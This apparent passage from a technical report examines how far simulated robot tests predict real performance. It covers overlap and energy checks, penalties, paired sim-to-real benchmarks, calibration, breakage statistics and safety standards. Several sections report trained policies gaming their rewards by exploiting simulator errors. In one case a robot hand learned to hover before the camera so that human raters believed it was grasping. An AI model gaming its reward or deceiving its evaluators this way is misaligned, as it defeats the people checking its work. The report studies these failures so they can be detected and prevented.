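Testing in a second engine catches only errors that the two engines don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner in the example scores 80% in the first engine and 75% in the second, but its true rate is 70%, so the second score is still 5 points too high. Genesis and Newton's MuJoCo solver use the same contact formulation, so moving between them is a much weaker test than it appears.

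A low score in the second engine doesn't prove that the policy exploits errors in the first. The second engine has errors too, and its simulated gripper may drop a mug that a real one would hold. The second engine also stops being a useful check if developers keep retraining the policy until it passes there, because the policy then adapts to both engines.

### Checks on overlap and energy

A more direct defence looks for the physical violation itself. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. If a simulated peg can sink a millimetre into the rim, the policy needs less precision than the real task demands. After each episode, the team's program took 1,000 points on and inside the peg and found the greatest depth d by which any of them overlapped the socket. It ignored episodes with an overlap above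 1 millimetre and multiplied the reward from the others by

1 − tanh(d/d₀)

where d₀ sets how quickly the reward shrinks with depth.

With both measures, the policy succeeded in about 85% to 88% of simulated trials, whether the team counted every success or only those with less than 0.5 millimetres of overlap. With one or neither, it stayed below 40% on either count. So the check helped the policy learn the task as well as removing false successes. This is the clearest evidence for any of these defences in contact-heavy work, although the comparison was in simulation.

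An overlap check can't detect excessive friction or a force without a source, but an energy check can detect the latter. At every timestep, the total energy of the robot and objects, including energy stored in soft contacts, should rise by no more than the work the motors do. Numerical errors make a small tolerance necessary, and a policy can learn to exploit it. With a tolerance of 1 millijoule and 500 steps a second, the policy can gain an extra half a watt, enough to lift the 0.3-kilogram mug by 17 centimetres every second. Detectors that look for sudden jumps, such as SimuGuard's, have the same weakness if developers use them during training, because a policy can learn to eject objects slowly enough to avoid detection.

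Neither check would have caught the sliding robot, which gained no energy and didn't have to enter the wall.

### Penalties and repairs

Developers often penalize exploits they know about. Baker and colleagues subtracted 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside the play area, to stop them from running away forever. The penalty did not apply to ramps, and the hiders later pushed those out through the walls.

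A broad penalty can punish good behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots rewarded by a model that scores camera images and sometimes gave points for moving the wrong object. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved failed on a drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers. It worked better to return the other objects to their starting positions in a copy of the scene, render the images again and score those. In one stacking arrangement, this raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated stacks of the wrong object. On a real robot, it reduced wrong-object failures by about 13 points, with a wide margin of error, and left the success rate unchanged. The fault was in the reward rather than the physics, but the same method applies to physics errors because it removes only the source of the false gain.

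A policy penalized for simulated force can learn to reduce that force without reducing the real load. DamageSim gives almost no weight to forces on the robot in the direction of its acceleration, so a policy could lower its penalty by taking impacts in that direction.

If developers can fix a simulator fault, doing so is usually better than penalizing policies for exploiting it. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), turned sliding off.

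### Watching the robot and attacking the simulator

Human review catches strange behaviour that nobody wrote a rule to detect, such as surfing on a box. It works less well for rare or subtle tricks. A reviewer who watches 100 episodes has a 37% chance of missing a trick that occurs in 1% of episodes. Reviewers also can't tell from video that a grip is slightly too strong.

If human judgments also serve as the reward, training reinforces behavior that fools the reviewer. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones where it seemed to be grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which only looked like grasping. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A tester can avoid the problem by viewing the scene from several angles and checking the simulator's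 list of contacts as well as the video.

Developers can also search for exploits before training a policy. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* requires that no sequence of permitted robot actions can make its simulations unstable or send objects flying. Over three rounds, one AI agent tries to break each simulation using permitted actions, and another repairs the faults it finds. This should remove the easy exploits, but box surfing appeared only after 380 million games, far more than developers can run in this kind of audit. They therefore have to repeat the search after training, starting from the states that the trained policy visits most.

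## What a simulated result supports about the real robot

Researchers check how well a simulated score predicts real performance by running similar tasks in simulation and on real robots and comparing the results. Several of these studies report close agreement, but they measure different kinds of agreement, and very few count harm.

### Rank, rate and individual failures

To measure whether a simulator ranks policies in the right order, researchers usually calculate Spearman's rank correlation. With n policies and no ties, it is

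ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A simulator matches real success rates if a policy that succeeds in 80% of real trials also succeeds in about 80% of simulated ones. The natural statistic for this is the average absolute difference between the two rates. Many papers instead report the Pearson correlation, which measures only how close the results lie to a straight line, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

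Small errors in an estimated success rate matter when a robot works all day. *HolidayFactory 1.0* calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate on independent jobs completes 20 in a row 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time.

To compare individual failures, researchers start each real trial and its simulated copy from the same state. They can then calculate the simulator's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures that also occur in simulation, and its precision, which is the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality. Suppose a mug breaks in 10 of 100 real trials and in 10 of their simulated copies, but it breaks in both versions of only one trial. The failure rates match, but the sensitivity is 10%, no better than chance. Because contact amplifies tiny differences, two real runs won't always match either, so it is fair to compare the simulator with a real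 repeat of each trial on how well each reproduces the original failures.

### Ten policies on RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten policies both in Isaac Sim and on real robots, with 180 real trials each.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 1 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2 | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 3 | 4 |
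| StarVLA-α | 3.2% | 1.7% | 4 | 6 (tied) |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.0% | 4.4% | 5 | 3 |
| π0 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 6 | 6 (tied) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 7 | 6 (tied) |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 8 | 2 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 9 | 9 |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

The rank correlation in this table is 0.63, but it drops to 0.27 without the two weakest policies. The real-robot ranks are also uncertain, because third, fourth and fifth place are separated by one success each (8, 7 and 6 of 180). InternVLA-A1 ranks second mostly because of two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, which account for 11 of its 13 successes.

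The rates aren't directly comparable because the real tests used their own set of 18 tasks. Human experts controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 76% of simulated trials and every real one. The benchmark also trained each model separately for the real robots, so the table compares types of model rather than one fixed policy in two settings.

Zhou and colleagues found a higher rank correlation, 0.81, between eight models' simulated success on seven RoboDojo tasks and their real success. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

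Comparisons between simulated and real results vary less with more trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that generates the camera images a policy would receive. The correlation between its results and a real-world leaderboard of eight policies rose as the number of trials increased.

### Sixteen tasks on four robot set-ups

In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) matched simulated and real tests more closely. They fine-tuned π0.5 on real data for each task, then ran the resulting policy in simulation and on the real robot with matching layouts and equal numbers of trials. They tested 22 combinations of task and robot, drawn from 16 tasks, ranging from sorting fruit to folding clothes, and four robot set-ups. Each score is the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed.

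The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.97, and the average difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated score was at most 0.11 below the real score and at most 0.08 above it. The rates agree well, about as closely as the number of trials allows. If each trial either passed or failed, with a 75% chance of success, the success rates of two sets of 50 real trials would differ by about 0.07 on average. Scores averaged over several stages vary somewhat less.

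The high correlation shows that tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in simulation. It doesn't establish that the simulator ranks policies correctly, because each point is a different combination of robot and task with its own policy. The real scores also range widely, from 0.24 for stacking blocks to 1.00 for sorting fruit, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A developer choosing between two policies for the same task may care about a difference of 0.03, which is smaller than the average error.

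### Three trials per task

Yu and colleagues report similar agreement in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, their test of GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks. The model succeeded in 20 of 48 simulated trials and 22 of 48 real ones. Ten tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one.

The ten matching tasks were all very easy or very hard for the model, which succeeded in all three trials or none. The success counts differed on every task where either setting gave a mixed result. A difference of one is well within chance, but three trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a policy that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The study also can't show whether the same starting positions lead to failure in both settings, because the positions weren't matched one to one.

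Some differences between the simulated and real results came from the scoring. When the task was to line up a charger with a socket, a person judged the real alignment by eye, while the simulator applied a fixed geometric tolerance. The one simulated trial that failed reached its limit on model calls while making repeated corrections. When Astra nested two paper cups, they toppled after release in one simulated trial but in none of the three real ones. That difference might reflect a contact error or chance.

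### Damage is almost never paired

None of these three benchmarks reports how often something broke in simulation and in reality. Yu and colleagues count damage as failure in their tasks with an orange segment and a jelly, but they don't report how many trials failed because of it. They also define damage as visible crushing in reality but as structural damage in simulation. Yang and colleagues compare task scores and had no measured contact forces to check the simulated ones against.

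Other studies come closer. Schober and colleagues compared predicted spills with real ones, and Ikemura and colleagues compared simulated stress in tofu with the water squeezed out of real foam. The transfer test in OopsieVerse counted topples and spills, but not breakages. Nobody has published a robot simulator's sensitivity in predicting breakage, so the best available evidence is a high correlation between simulated and real success rates. This evidence is indirect because a policy can complete the same share of tasks in both settings while hitting the shelf much harder in one of them.

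### What calibration needs

System identification can make a simulator match one particular robot and its objects more closely. It requires recordings in which the unknown properties visibly affect the motion, and separate recordings to check the result.

Yang and colleagues' procedure for a robot arm shows how much work this takes. Each seven-jointed arm has 98 unknown values, including the masses of its links and the friction in its joints, and the team made 18 recordings per arm to estimate them. They moved the joints at constant speeds in both directions to estimate friction, swung them back and forth to estimate the inertia of the drives, and moved all seven together to help separate the remaining values. Even then, different combinations of values could fit the same measurements, so the team kept its estimates close to the design data.

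The team then tested the calibrated arms on a 33-second recording that it hadn't used for fitting. The joint angles were off by 0.006 to 0.035 radians and the torques by 0.7 to 4.0 newton-metres, depending on the joint. The largest torque error, at the base of the right arm, corresponds to a force of 5 newtons at a gripper 80 centimetres from that joint, which is more than the weight of the empty mug. The simulation may be accurate enough to predict where the arm goes, but its torque errors are too large for checking a gentle touch.

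Calibration brought the simulated task scores only slightly closer to the real ones. In the 14 comparisons made both before and after calibration, the average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. Eight differences shrank, five stayed the same and one grew.

#### A sponge that only one family of engines could lift

The same study shows that contact settings fitted in one physics engine can fail in another. Yang and colleagues recorded a real robot handling each of five objects once, then replayed its commands in simulation. They fitted the objects' contact settings in MuJoCo and used the same settings in MuJoCo Warp and PhysX. The table shows the position error in millimetres, before and after fitting, for the three objects tracked in three dimensions.

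| Object | MuJoCo | MuJoCo Warp | PhysX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 40 → 25 | 41 → 25 | 39 → 26 |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 11.0 → 11.5 |
| Sponge | 35 → 21 | 60 → 22 | 26 → 525 |

With the fitted settings, the PhysX gripper failed to lift the sponge, probably because MuJoCo's settings for soft contact have no exact equivalent in PhysX, though Yang and colleagues don't rule out other causes. The other two objects, a pen and a shuttlecock, rolled away in PhysX before the gripper closed. The team fixed this by adding strong rotational damping. For the pen, this damping would stop a free spin within a few milliseconds, so it is a workaround rather than a measurement of rolling friction.

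Fitting the sponge directly in PhysX made the gripper's angle much more accurate, but the fingers then sank up to 36 millimetres into a sponge that measures 118 by 83 by 32 millimetres. The fitting procedure scored only positions and gripper angles, so it could reproduce the right motion through unrealistic contact.

Fitting a simulation to recorded motion can also leave an important property undetermined. The simulated kettle followed the recorded path about equally well at any mass from 0.4 to 1.6 kilograms. The difference in mass hardly matters for the lift, but if the robot drops the kettle, the heaviest version lands with four times the momentum of the lightest.

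Settings fitted to one task may fail on another because some fitted values compensate for effects the engine leaves out, and others had too little influence on the recorded motion to be determined. The tossed cube is an example of the first problem, since its best-fitting friction coefficient was different in each of the three engines. A tester should weigh the objects, measure what else can be measured directly, and then check the fit on a different kind of motion. The printed door handles and outlets from Xiang and colleagues would suit this check because a tester can change their resistance without changing their appearance. The tester could then fit the simulator at one resistance and test it at another.

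### No breakages in 1,000 trials

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent simulated trials without breaking anything. If the simulator's true breakage rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1000

which drops to 5% when p is 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the simulated breakage rate is at most about 0.3%. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number.

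This limit applies to the simulator. To get a limit for the real robot, the tester also needs the simulator's sensitivity, s. If the real breakage rate is r, the simulated rate is at least s·r, so

r ≤ 0.3%/s

| Share of real breakages that the simulator registers | Limit on the real rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| One in two | 0.6% |
| One in five | 1.5% |
| One in twenty | 6% |
| Unknown | None |

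False breakages only raise the simulated rate, so the upper limit on the real rate still holds. But if the simulator's sensitivity (the share of real breakages it reproduces) is unknown, it could be close to zero, and the real rate could be anything. For example, a simulator that treats every glass as unbreakable would show no breakages in a million trials, however often the real robot breaks them.

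Measuring the damage model's sensitivity requires real breakages. Suppose a tester reproduces 20 of them in simulation and the model registers 4. The best estimate of its sensitivity is then 20%, but with so few cases the true value could be as low as 7%. At 7%, the limit on the real breakage rate rises from 1.5% to about 4.2%. The 0.3% limit on the simulated rate and the 7% could each be wrong, so the 4.2% limit is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence.

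Running more simulated trials is an easy way to tighten the limit on the real breakage rate. With a known sensitivity of one in five, 15,000 trials without a breakage would bring that limit down to 0.1%. The extra trials wouldn't improve the estimate of the sensitivity itself. Sensitivity may also differ between kinds of accident, so a figure measured on dropped mugs may not apply to mugs that a cable pulls off the table. The simulated trials also have to resemble real use. If none of them includes a wet mug, they provide no evidence about wet mugs.

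### Correcting simulated results with real trials

For common events, a few real trials can correct many simulated ones. The tester runs a large number of simulated trials, then repeats a random sample of them on the real robot from the same starting positions. The corrected estimate is

corrected rate = S + (R − S′)

where S is the failure rate in all the simulated trials, R is the real failure rate in the sample, and S′ is the simulated failure rate in that same sample. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

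Suppose the gripper drops the mug in 14% of 10,000 simulated trials. In a sample of 100 trials run both ways, the real robot drops it 15 times and the simulated robot 12 times, including 10 trials in which both drop it. The corrected rate is 14 + 15 − 12 = 17%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of 7 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision without a simulator would take about 180 real trials. The reduction in real trials depends on how closely the simulated drops match the real ones, trial by trial. If they were unrelated, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the real trials alone.

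A simulator saves few real trials when the event being tested is rare. If the robot breaks a mug once in 1,000 real trials, a sample of 100 contains no breakage nine times out of ten, so the tester usually has no real breakages to correct the simulator's estimate with. To be 95% confident that the simulator misses fewer than one breakage per 1,000 trials, the tester needs about 3,000 real trials without a missed breakage. At 90 seconds each, the time López Guevara and colleagues needed per pour, those trials take 75 hours. The same number of real trials without a breakage would show, without a simulator, that the robot breaks a mug less than once per 1,000 trials.

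Concentrating the real trials on situations that look risky in simulation finds problems sooner, but many real trials are still needed elsewhere. Suppose the simulated breakages all occur in 5% of the situations. Real breakages might still occur in the other 95%, and it would take about 2,850 real trials in those situations to show that they add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall breakage rate.

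An easier way is to use the simulator only to estimate how often a mug falls and how fast it lands, and to estimate the chance of breakage from the real drop tests suggested earlier. Falls are common enough that a modest number of real trials can correct the simulated fall rate. The result is then only as accurate as the simulated distribution of impact speeds, which is easier to check than a breakage rate of one in 1,000.

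### Guidance and safety standards

Some of the most developed guidance on trusting simulations comes from medicine. The V&V 40 standard (2018) from the engineering society ASME and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computational modeling for medical devices (2023) both start from the decision the model will inform. The more the decision relies on the model, and the worse the consequences of a mistake, the stronger the evidence has to be. Developers have to check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its results with physical measurements, and explain why those measurements are relevant to the intended use.

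Neither document was written for household robots, but the same reasoning applies. A team risks little if it uses a simulator to choose which of two policies to try on hardware first and the simulator is wrong. It needs far more evidence, including forces measured in comparable contacts, to skip the hardware test before a robot works beside people.

Robot safety standards deal mainly with injuries to people, so they set no breaking limits for mugs. ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set limits on the force and pressure that a robot may exert on different parts of the body when it shares a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robot applications, incorporated much of this material. ISO/PAS 5672 (2023) describes how to measure the force and pressure of such contacts by having the real robot hit or press an instrument whose spring and padding imitate the body part.

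The standard test method for contact with people is physical measurement, though what a manufacturer must legally measure depends on the country and the applicable standard. The method doesn't use contact forces from a physics engine, and the studies covered here give no reason to accept them as a replacement. A simulation can still help designers choose which movements and body parts to measure.

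### The case for simulation

A simulated robot can hit a simulated person without hurting anyone. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that hardware trials are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Some tests would be unethical outside simulation, such as having an untested policy wash a frail patient a thousand times.

Simulation also lets testers isolate causes, as Zhou and colleagues did by replaying episodes with one setting changed. Testers cannot repeat a real accident with only the friction changed. The paired studies suggest simulation can estimate ordinary success rates to within a few percentage points when researchers match the scenes carefully and train the policies on real data.

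These advantages are greatest when a tester is looking for hazards. A simulated accident gives the tester a specific situation to reproduce with a spare mug or a dummy hand, and a few real trials may be enough to confirm it. If the simulation shows no accidents, that result is much harder to confirm. Running thousands of simulated trials helps less than it seems to, because they all share the same contact model, and an accident that the model can't produce won't appear in any of them.
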